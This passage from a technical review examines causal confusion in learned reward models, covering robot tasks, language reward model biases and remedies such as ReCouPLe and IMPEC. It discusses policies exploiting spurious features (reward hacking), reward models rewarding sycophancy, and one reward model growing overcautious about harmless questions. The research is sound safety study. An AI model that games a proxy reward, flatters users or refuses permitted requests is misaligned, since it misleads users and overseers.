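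This supports the claim that causal confusion can be worse in a large model than in a small one, but not that it keeps growing with size. The number of weights appears only in the second term, which shrinks as p grows. Once the model is very wide, extra width adds no penalty, while more data reduces the existing penalty. The result is also limited to a model whose hidden layer never changes, whereas an ordinary network can learn new features in that layer.

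### When a small model cannot represent the reward

In Bombari and Mondelli's linear analysis, a small model can represent the correct rule exactly. A model too small to represent the rule may need to use a spurious feature instead.

Suppose the feeding robot's reward is again −|d|, where d is the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but this time the training data cover both sides evenly. A spurious input z equals −|d| plus independent noise with a quarter of the variance of |d|. A linear model fitted by least squares gives d no weight, because −|d| neither rises nor falls with d over the whole range. It gives z a weight of 0.8. A network with two hidden units can compute |d| as max(d, 0) + max(−d, 0), so it fits the reward better and doesn't rely on z. This may partly explain why larger reward models did better in the Feeding experiments.

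The amount of capacity needed depends on the data. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) examines this for behaviour cloning, the form of imitation learning in which a network copies recorded actions. On earlier benchmarks with synthetic data, researchers typically use networks with about 0.5 million parameters, and larger ones help little. On tasks with human-like data, good performance could require about 500 million parameters, even though the inputs were simple state readings rather than images. The study measured how well the policies performed, not which features they used, but it suggests that a network large enough for program-generated data may be far too small for human data. The robot study used small networks and program-written labels, so it is weak evidence about the best size for human preferences.

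In another study of behaviour cloning, *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) measured causality directly. They trained networks to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play. In a toy problem, more training data and deeper networks produced a more causal policy for some types of causal reasoning. They found a similar trend when they varied the size and training time of game-playing models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

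This is the most direct evidence that scaling can reduce causal confusion, and the benefit of more data fits de Haan and colleagues' results. However, these models learned from recorded actions, and no policy was trained against them. A policy trained against a reward model can find inputs that the model overrates.

### The argument about static data

Some alignment researchers have argued that scaling up training on a fixed dataset cannot remove causal confusion. Their example concerns a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days. A model sees the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. Suppose the person buys ice cream on 90% of the sunny days when they wear shorts, and on 25% of the cloudy ones. The chance of ice cream given shorts then depends on the climate:

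P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90·s + 0.25·(1 − s),

where s is the fraction of shorts-wearing days that are sunny. In a place where s is 0.8, the answer is 77%. In a place where s is 0.2, it is 38%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both places will learn 57.5%, which is wrong in each. More data will only make that estimate more precise, and a larger network can't improve on it because the input says nothing about the sun.

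Labeling each place would let the model learn separate rates, but the model could still give bad advice. Because shorts and ice cream sales are strongly correlated, it might suggest handing out shorts to increase sales, which would not work. The researchers expect such mistakes to matter most when a system trained to predict has to act, because its actions create situations that are not in the data.

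Formal results support the part of the argument about hidden causes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behaviour cloning can match an expert when there are no unobserved confounders, but is not guaranteed to otherwise. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested methods in simulated mazes where the distribution of an unobserved factor changed after training. The success rate of every method without a causal adjustment fell to near zero, while methods with the adjustment kept much more of their performance. Neither result shows what a larger network would do.

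One reply to the argument is that a larger model can compress its training data more efficiently, and a causal mistake is a shallow pattern that compresses the data poorly. As models improve, fewer explanations can compress the data equally well, but the true causal structure always remains among them. Once the model has seen enough about shorts, ice cream and the sun in other contexts, it should therefore discard the link between shorts and ice cream.

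A related objection is that deep networks can infer hidden variables, such as something that makes people buy both sunscreen and ice cream. Proponents of the argument answer that a model trained on static data could infer candidates for such variables, but could never identify the right ones without interventions or labels for the different environments. They also say that further training after deployment may only teach the model the spurious correlations of its new setting.

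The compression reply is convincing only if the data contain enough exceptions that a model using the shortcut would have to memorise many examples. In Sagawa and colleagues' synthetic data, the spurious rule left fewer examples to memorise, so a preference for short descriptions would favour it. A broad collection of text differs because it describes the same things in many situations and includes direct explanations of cause and effect. The proponents' answer is overstated for prediction, since sunscreen sales may indicate the weather well enough to give accurate forecasts. It is stronger for intervention, because accurate forecasts don't by themselves show what handing out shorts would do.

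For reward models, the contents of the fixed dataset matter most. A preference pair can act as an intervention if the two answers differ in only one feature. Skalse and colleagues proved that a fixed set of comparisons with full coverage can in principle be enough to find the best policy. But a larger model can't supply missing comparisons or recover a causal feature that can't be inferred from the inputs.

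### Applying these results to reward models

In preference learning, the exceptions are the pairs in which the spurious feature favours the losing item. The memorisation mechanism may be weak when labels are clean and the causal features are easy to read. In the robot tasks with error-free labels, the true reward explained every preference, so a network that learned it would have had nothing to memorise. Random labelling mistakes do not give the spurious rule an advantage, because it still leaves more pairs to memorise. In the earlier example with 10% of labels wrong, it leaves 14% of the pairs, compared with 10% for the causal rule.

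The spurious rule becomes easier to learn when the causal feature is hard to detect. For example, a network can detect a proof's length far more reliably than its correctness. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that a correct rule may be accurate but complex, so training favours a simpler, spurious one. This may have happened in some of the robot tasks, but their analysis doesn't cover it.

Memorised exceptions are also unlikely to explain the whole decline in the first robot test. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, larger models did better once the spurious information was removed, but larger robot reward models still did slightly worse when given only the hand-picked features.

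A bigger difficulty is that worst-group error is the wrong measure for a reward model. The model in the earlier example gives a weight of 0.95 to the causal feature and 0.05 to the spurious one. If the causal feature favours the winner by one unit and the spurious feature favours the loser by one unit, the winner still scores 0.90 higher. The model can therefore rank every exception of this kind correctly, with a worst-group error of zero, and a policy can still exploit it, as that example showed.

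Bombari and Mondelli's C can detect such a small weight, but it is also a poor measure of the damage. If the model's outputs and the true values are both standardised, the average squared error on examples with independently drawn x and z is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This bound is about 0.27 when C is 0.5 and 0.0025 when C is 0.05. A policy selects values of z that score well instead of drawing z independently, so the error on its states can be much larger than the bound.

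For the same reason, a larger reward model may improve on every average measure and still fail under optimisation. If extra capacity or pretraining cuts the weight on the spurious feature from 0.05 to 0.01, the policy has to push that feature five times as far before a worthless state outscores the good behaviour. The larger model prevents the failure only if the policy can't push the feature that far. Otherwise, the policy will fail just as badly as before.

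## Language reward models: their spurious features and the effect of size

A policy that writes text can make an answer longer, add headings and bullet points, remove any expression of doubt, or agree with whatever the user has said, without improving the content. Language reward models often overrate each of these features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists reports of several such biases and of less obvious ones, such as a preference for redundant white space or invented supporting details. Some of these features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts line breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold text.

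A simple count can show that long answers get high scores, but not whether the reward model favors length itself, because long answers may also contain more information. To separate the two, researchers change one attribute of an answer and check whether the score changes.

### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) starts from the obvious method of averaging the scores of answers that have an attribute and subtracting the average for those that don't. If the negative film reviews in a test set contain more typos than the positive ones, this method will make a reward model that dislikes typos and ignores sentiment appear to prefer positive reviews.

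The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where R is the reward model's score, X is a prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the same answer with and without the attribute. Only one version of each answer exists, so Reber and colleagues ask a language model to write the other. Unfortunately, language models also make changes that nobody asked for. In one of their examples, a review full of typos scored −7.6. They asked for a version that didn't start with a vowel, and GPT-4o corrected the typos as well, so the score rose to −5.6. A comparison of those two versions would suggest that the reward model dislikes initial vowels.

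Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time, so that it starts with a vowel again, and compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling and both scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. The method gives an unbiased estimate if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a reward model penalised typos only in formal answers.

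To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. The true effect of an initial vowel should be about zero however many typos there are. As they added more, the simple average and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for initial vowels, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and varied the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the test data. The simple average changed with that correlation, while the double rewrite again stayed near zero.

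On several leading reward models, the simple average gave much larger estimates of length's effect than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement, which is a reason for caution about studies that report only correlations. Length could still be a problem, since a policy can exploit even a small weight on it and the study did not train any policies. The quality of the rewrites is also a matter of judgement, since there are no correct rewrites to compare them with.

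### Spurious for whom?

A causal effect of length on the score is a fault only if people don't want longer answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore showed rewritten pairs to people as well as to models. They used the double rewrite to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They then compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models trained on the same preference dataset and three commercial language models acting as judges.

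On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for list formatting, at roughly 15%, because people usually preferred the version with a list, as the models did. This was the models' strongest preference, and they chose the list 89.5% of the time.

The overall rate of choosing flattering answers isn't enough to show whether a reward model judges flattery as people do. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, or slightly less, yet they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. The language models acting as judges were worse, choosing the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

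Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Even a correct reward model could prefer lists more often than people did, so the models' 89.5% rate doesn't show that they exaggerated the human preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. If a list added exactly 0.64 to the score of every answer, the reward model would prefer the list in every pair that was otherwise identical. An exaggerated bonus of 5 would produce the same rate, because the rate counts only which answer scored higher.

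Across the five features, the mean correlation with human preference was slightly negative (−0.12), but with the models' preference it was positive (+0.36). This difference in sign makes the correlations more convincing, because no rescaling of the scores would remove it.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use correctness rather than people's choices as the standard. A reward model may take length into account, as long as length doesn't change whether it prefers a right answer to a wrong one. They gave five reward models wrong answers to school mathematics problems, each paired with a correct answer that was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less accurate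 when the correct answer was wordy, apparently because they had been trained on data selected to discourage wordiness.

The same five models penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version serves users better.

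A feature can also be spurious relative to a written set of principles. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of an AI labeller guided by the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. Sycophancy predicts these labels because the labeller favours it, so the reward model has learned the labels correctly, and sycophancy is spurious only relative to the constitution.

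### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known early experiment on reward model size. The experiment measured the total true reward that a policy gained or lost, not whether larger reward models rely less on such features. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

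They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured the movement as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

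Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). (The second formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold very close to the start.)

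For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so one can convert the peak's position into a number of samples. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. If β falls to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 answers and the gold score there is 25% higher. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000.

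As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly, so the policy could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall, and that score peaked higher. More training data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size. This differs from Tien and colleagues' EPIC comparison, where a better fit on familiar states did not mean a better fit on the states the policy visited.

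Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it did not overoptimise more. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. This surprised Gao and colleagues and contrasts with Pan and colleagues' results, where larger policies often exploited a fixed proxy more. The experiment tested only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a sudden change like the one in the traffic simulation.

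### Why overoptimisation is wider than causal confusion

A falling gold score doesn't show that a proxy relied on a spurious feature. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using an existing classification of the ways optimising a measure can go wrong.

Random error in the proxy is enough to make its score misleading. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Of any gain in the proxy's score, the share that is real is

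Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of the gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. The true reward stays below the proxy but keeps rising, so this kind of noise can't explain why the true reward later falls.

A proxy can also extend a sound rule too far, as with the feeding robot's spoon. For example, it might reward length beyond the point where length helps. In causal confusion, by contrast, length and quality might both result from how much the writer knows, so adding words would not improve an answer of any length. A capable policy might also deliberately manipulate the proxy, though Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for that.

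They attribute most of the fall in the gold score, and so most of β, to rules that fail outside the training data. They expect causal confusion to behave more like noise and slow the initial rise, which α describes. On this reading, larger proxies generalised better, but the reinforcement learning results do not clearly show that they were less causally confused, because the same α fitted every size. However, the two errors are hard to separate. A small weight on a spurious feature does most of its damage outside the training range, so causal confusion could also contribute to β.

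Any bias in the gold model also counts as part of the true reward, so if it overrates long answers, a proxy that learns to do the same is correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures how well small reward models imitate a large one, not how well they capture what people want. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture and similar pretraining, and a larger proxy may have resembled the gold model for that reason. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer to human labels.

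### Larger models trained on human votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, avoided the gold model by using votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They formed 15 million pairs in which one answer had a higher net vote than the other, and trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict which one. All three saw each pair once, with the same learning rate and batch size. The team then tracked their loss on other datasets as the amount of training data grew:

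| Type of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: detect errors or irrelevance in well-written answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective: identify the correct answer in mathematics, code or factual questions | No test improves | Mixed, and some harder tests get worse | Improves throughout |
| Subjective: match the preferences of chat users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

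The larger models' advantage was clearest on tests with answers that can be checked. On the subjective tests, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models performed about equally. On one safety test, more training improved the smallest model, made little difference to the middle one and made the largest worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 72-billion-parameter model had become too cautious about questions that only sound dangerous.

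They also measured how closely predictions followed length and formatting. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where people preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose steadily, with little change in the first. The models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the human votes did, though this correlation tended to weaken with more data and larger models. (As with list formatting, the stronger correlation isn't proof of over-reliance by itself, since a good model predicts the more likely choice without reproducing the noise in people's votes.)

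This may explain part of the flat result on subjective tests. If chat users and GPT-4 favour long, heavily formatted answers, a model that gives less weight to style will agree with them less often. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the subjective tests, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it did slightly worse. More training data still didn't improve results on these tests.

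Their adjustment also allows a more direct test of size. It takes the difference between two answers' scores and adds whatever weights on length, lists, headings and bold text best fit the test labels. If accuracy jumps after the adjustment, the reward model's own treatment of style was costing it correct answers. The following results are for models fine-tuned on ordinary preference datasets without the StackExchange training. The test asks them to reject answers containing inserted factual errors:

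| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion, before / after adjustment | 72 billion, before / after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 51.9% / 78.3% | 77.5% / 81.0% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 57.4% / 80.2% | 70.9% / 80.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 57.0% / 82.2% | 77.1% / 85.7% |

The larger model led by 14 to 26 points before the adjustment and by less than four afterwards, so most of its advantage on this test came from handling style better. The adjustment also helped the larger model less on two other adversarial tests, with all three datasets. These results are probably the best available evidence that larger language reward models rely less on spurious features, because both sizes were fine-tuned on the same data.

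The weights were fitted to the test labels themselves, which makes the adjusted figures slightly too high. Better pretraining may explain some of the larger model's advantage, as with Pham and colleagues' image classifiers.

Besides measuring accuracy on fixed pairs, Wang and colleagues used the StackExchange-trained models to choose the best of 256 answers. The 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one and did clearly better on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is instructed to value concision. On AlpacaEval, whose judge favours longer answers, the two models' results differed only after correcting for length. The team also used reward models in reinforcement learning, but only ones with 72 billion parameters, so that experiment does not show whether larger reward models are harder to exploit.

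### Agreement with the user and other tests of robustness

Fein and colleagues' study includes two reward models from the same training pipeline, built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers selected questions that each model answered correctly by itself, then added a suggestion from the user. A good reward model would never side with a user who is wrong and always side with one who is right:

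| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The larger Qwen3 model did better in both cases. Its preferences for statements of high or low confidence also matched the correctness of the answer more closely, though both correlations were low (0.182 against 0.068). But the three models with 8 billion parameters range from 23.7% to 58.3% in the first column, a wider spread than the gap between the two sizes. Two of those three share a base model, Llama 3.1, so the training data and method must account for much of the difference. Someone choosing a reward model by size alone could easily end up with a more sycophantic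 one.

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that, among small models that score images of fantasy characters against a description, larger models were less sycophantic (correlation −0.96). However, the reported p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of only about six models, and these were general vision-language models, not trained reward models. The study suggests that larger models may have seen more varied training data, including more examples of honest criticism.

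Other robustness tests change the input in ways that should not affect which answer scores higher. *reWordBench* (2025) found that minor changes of this kind could push the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. *Reward Auditor* (2025) estimated how much such changes harmed many reward models on chat questions, including three InternLM2 models of different sizes. Averaged over five changes to the style of the answer, the estimated harm was 0.52 for the model with 1.8 billion parameters, 0.75 for 7 billion and 0.67 for 20 billion. For five changes to the prompt, the averages were 0.28, 0.25 and 0.44. The harm did not fall steadily with size for either type of change, and the largest model was the most sensitive to changes in the prompt.

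On the same benchmark, larger reward models in the Skywork family appear to be harmed less by changes of style. The average harm was 0.35 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.07 for one with 27 billion. But the smaller model started from Llama 3.1 and the larger from Gemma 2, so they also differ in architecture and pretraining data.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested whether models that score a robot's behaviour score it differently when someone rephrases the instruction. Two models trained specifically to give rewards, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were much more consistent than general-purpose models, most of which were probably far larger. This is good evidence that scale alone isn't enough to make a model consistent, but it doesn't show that a larger reward model would do worse with the same specialised training.

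Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models may already allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. Two of the four are versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 27 billion parameters, trained on the same preference data, and people have judged all the rewritten pairs. But the published results average over the four models, so they don't show whether jargon or vagueness affected the larger Gemma model's scores less.

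## Remedies in the feedback: which comparisons and reasons to collect

A designer who knows which inputs are spurious can sometimes delete them, as Tien and colleagues did in Reacher. But designers often don't know which features are spurious, and they can't delete some features, such as the length of a written answer. A more general remedy is to train the reward model on comparisons that break the correlation between the causal and spurious features.

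The earlier worked example, with its learned reward of a·x + b·z, shows why this helps. In that example, x and z always moved together, so the labels determined only a + b. Pairs that differ only in x determine a. If a pair differs only in z, the person should call it a tie, and that label pushes b towards zero.

The size of the difference matters. For a tie, the usual loss on a score difference of Δ is

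−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

which has its minimum of about 0.69 at Δ = 0. Suppose b is 0.05. If z differs by 1 between the two items, Δ is 0.05 and the loss is only 0.0003 above its minimum, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If z differs by 100, Δ is 5 and the loss is 1.8 above its minimum. The most useful pairs therefore differ in the spurious feature by as much as a policy could make them differ. A robot dataset with no fast spinning can't supply such pairs for joint speed.

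### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

One way to get these pairs is to train a policy on the flawed reward. The policy goes to the states that the reward overrates, and people can then compare those states with ordinary behaviour. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, and their policies did worse when they collected all the comparisons at the start.

Tien and colleagues tried this on a reward model that was already misidentified. They trained the reward model and a policy as before, then sampled 10 trajectories from the policy. They labelled every pair within that sample and every pair of one sampled and one original trajectory. After adding these labels to the dataset, they trained the reward model for 10 more epochs and the policy for 100 more iterations. They ran 50 rounds, for a total of 500 new trajectories. Even with their smallest dataset of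 40 original trajectories, each round would add at least 445 pairs. Test error stayed very low, but the policy's true reward and success rate remained poor.

Tien and colleagues don't explain why fresh comparisons didn't reliably repair the reward. The policy may already have been stuck. A robot arm that has learned to spin may never produce behaviour between spinning and reaching, so the new labels show that spinning is bad but not what to do instead. Christiano and colleagues started with an untrained policy, so their comparisons covered the full range from random to skilled behaviour. Correcting one error may also have led the policy to exploit another. Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary, and it covers only one schedule of updates. It shows that fresh comparisons don't reliably repair a bad reward, but it is weak evidence against collecting them from the beginning.

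### Choosing the most informative trajectory

Chen and colleagues developed IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), which chooses its questions from recorded trajectories. Its reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Drawing ten sets of weights gives ten reward functions that are all plausible given the labels so far. In the water-glass example, some might reward still water and others might reward reaching the goal. They would disagree about an agent standing still in a corner, so a person's judgement of that trajectory would be evidence against some of them.

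The method repeats four steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels.
2. Pick the unranked trajectory whose place in a ranked chain would tell the most about the weights.
3. Ask the person to compare it with members of the chain until its place is clear. The reward model's prediction narrows the search, and trajectories that the person judges equal share a place.
4. Label every pair formed by the new trajectory and the rest of the chain, since it must beat everything below it and lose to everything above it.

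Step 2 uses the information gain

I = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) · ln[Pᵢ(k) / P̄(k)],

where M is the number of sampled reward functions, Pᵢ(k) is the probability that function i gives to rank k, and P̄(k) is the average of those probabilities. If all ten functions agree, every ratio is 1 and the gain is zero. If each is certain of a different rank, the gain is ln 10, or about 2.3.

Step 4 gets more labels from each question. A chain of 30 trajectories without ties implies 435 labelled pairs, but an ideal sorting method needs only about 108 comparisons to build it. But one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and so create many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to noise and kept noise low in their tests.

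Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six tasks on a grid. In Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava, the agent carries the glass of water. In the other tasks, the training environments have a regularity that disappears at test time. The goal is usually in one place (Lava-Position), the target door is usually in the upper wall (Go to Door), or the key is usually yellow (Fetch). Trajectories with low returns made up at most 10% of the data, to imitate settings where failures are expensive. Each method could ask 300 questions, or 600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door. A policy then trained on the learned reward, with five random seeds:

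| Task | Random pairs | Most informative pairs | IMPEC | p-value, IMPEC against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had the highest mean true return on every task except Go to Door, where all four methods, including one not in the table, did badly. The statistical evidence is weak. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that the p-values are at most 0.1, but their full list includes the two larger values above. With six tasks, even a single p-value of 0.01 is only modest support.

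Most of the difference came from how often a run learned the spurious goal. On Lava, the standard deviation across seeds was 12.83 for random pairs and 1.97 for IMPEC. In a separate test with 25 seeds, 6 runs failed with random pairs and 2 failed with IMPEC. Choosing informative pairs without building a ranked chain also led to 6 failures, so the ranking seems to matter, although these counts are small.

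Asking more questions also worked eventually. Some runs still failed with 900 random comparisons, and it took 1,500 to reduce the spread to IMPEC's level. IMPEC required about a fifth of that human effort, since it used 150 initial pairs and another 150 questions for ranking. Chen and colleagues describe the difference in data as tenfold because they count only the initial pairs.

IMPEC can only choose comparisons from recorded behaviour. In Dynamic Obstacles, an obstacle sometimes stops the agent away from the goal, so the water is still even though the agent hasn't succeeded. Chen and colleagues included the task partly for that reason. If every recorded agent stopped only at the goal, no choice of comparisons could reveal that the learned reward function was rewarding still water instead of success.

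### Asking for the reason

A person can also say why one trajectory is better. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues attach a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each reason into a direction in the reward model's space of trajectory representations.

An encoder, the only part that training changes, converts each trajectory into a vector φ. A fixed language model converts the task description into a vector t and the reason into a vector g. The reward is φ·t. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

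φ∥ = (φ·g / ‖g‖²) g, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward then splits into r∥ = φ∥·t and r⊥ = φ⊥·t. With t = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and φ = (3, 2), for example, the total reward is 5, of which 3 lies along the reason and 2 does not. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The *reason loss* is the usual Bradley-Terry loss computed from r∥ alone, so the stated reason has to account for the label.
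- The *consistency loss* limits the influence of everything else. The strict version is (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which pushes the two remainders to be equal. A looser version encourages the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥.
- The *ratio loss* penalises r∥ when it exceeds a set share of the total, which prevents the whole reward from collapsing onto the reason.

The finished reward depends only on the trajectory and the task, so nobody has to supply reasons while the policy trains.

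A reason can't by itself teach the encoder what "larger" looks like. If the larger cube is always red, the encoder can represent redness along the reason's direction and still fit every label. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained on several tasks in which the larger cube's colour varied. It was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when the robot had to place it in a bin, but the reason was the same for both tasks. Size is then the feature that explains both sets of labels along the reason's single direction. An ordinary reward model trained on both tasks can instead learn a different colour rule for each.

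The test swapped the colours. These are the shares of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, averaged over three seeds:

| Reward model | Pick, two tasks, numerical inputs | Place, two tasks, numerical inputs | Pick, four tasks, images | Pull, four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.167 | 0.053 |
| Several tasks, no reasons | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.533 | 0.587 |
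| Several tasks, reasons as an extra loss | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.833 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.960 | 0.987 |

The single-task scores of 0.167 and 0.053 are far below chance, as expected of a model that follows colour. ReCouPLe's gains are large with images but uneven with numerical inputs. With four tasks and numerical inputs, the strict version scored 0.860 on Pull, below the 0.907 of the multi-task model without reasons. The looser version did better on another set of tasks, where the reasons varied and the background colour was the spurious feature.

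Much of the benefit came from the consistency loss. Without it, mean accuracy on colour-swapped pairs fell from 0.872 to 0.726 in the two-task setting. Training needed to stop other features from explaining the label as well as reward the stated feature.

Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards generally succeeded more often than those trained with the alternatives. However, Hwang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from existing recordings scored by the reward model. Such a policy has little chance to discover behavior like the very fast spinning in Reacher, so this test is less demanding than the ones in which Tien and colleagues' rewards failed.

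People may not need to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 0.783. The multi-task model's 0.600 is a fairer comparison than the single-task model's 0.540, which Hwang and colleagues use. Using 16 different wordings of the reason instead of one raised accuracy from 0.820 to 0.867.

The reliability of the reasons is a greater concern than their wording. In these experiments, programs generated the reasons from the rules or the true reward that decided the labels. People may misremember why they chose something, or mention only the reason easiest to put into words. Suppose someone prefers a trajectory because it avoids a collision but says it was faster. The reason loss will then train the model to reward speed, and the consistency loss will suppress the difference in collisions that decided the preference. A wrong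 reason could therefore be worse than no reason. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be noisy or costly, and suggest asking for them only where they would help most.

### Swapping in answers to other prompts

With text, a developer can create new pairs without asking anyone for more judgements. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assume that real quality depends on the prompt, while artefacts such as length, bold type and stock phrases belong to the answers alone. They take a prompt with its winning and losing answers, then add the winning and losing answers from two other prompts chosen at random. The six answers form 15 pairs, of which 14 are new. They label an answer written for the original prompt as better than any answer written for another prompt, and they label two answers written for other prompts as a tie.

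Suppose the long answer wins every comparison in the original data, so length predicts every label. Eight of the new pairs compare an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt. The long answer wins two of these, the short answer wins two, and the other four compare two long answers or two short ones. Four of the six ties also pair a long answer with a short one. Length therefore doesn't predict the label in the new pairs.

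Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs and a reward model built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They expanded the training set to 2.4 million pairs, adding only new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted poorly. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the reward models selected the best of 64 answers, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

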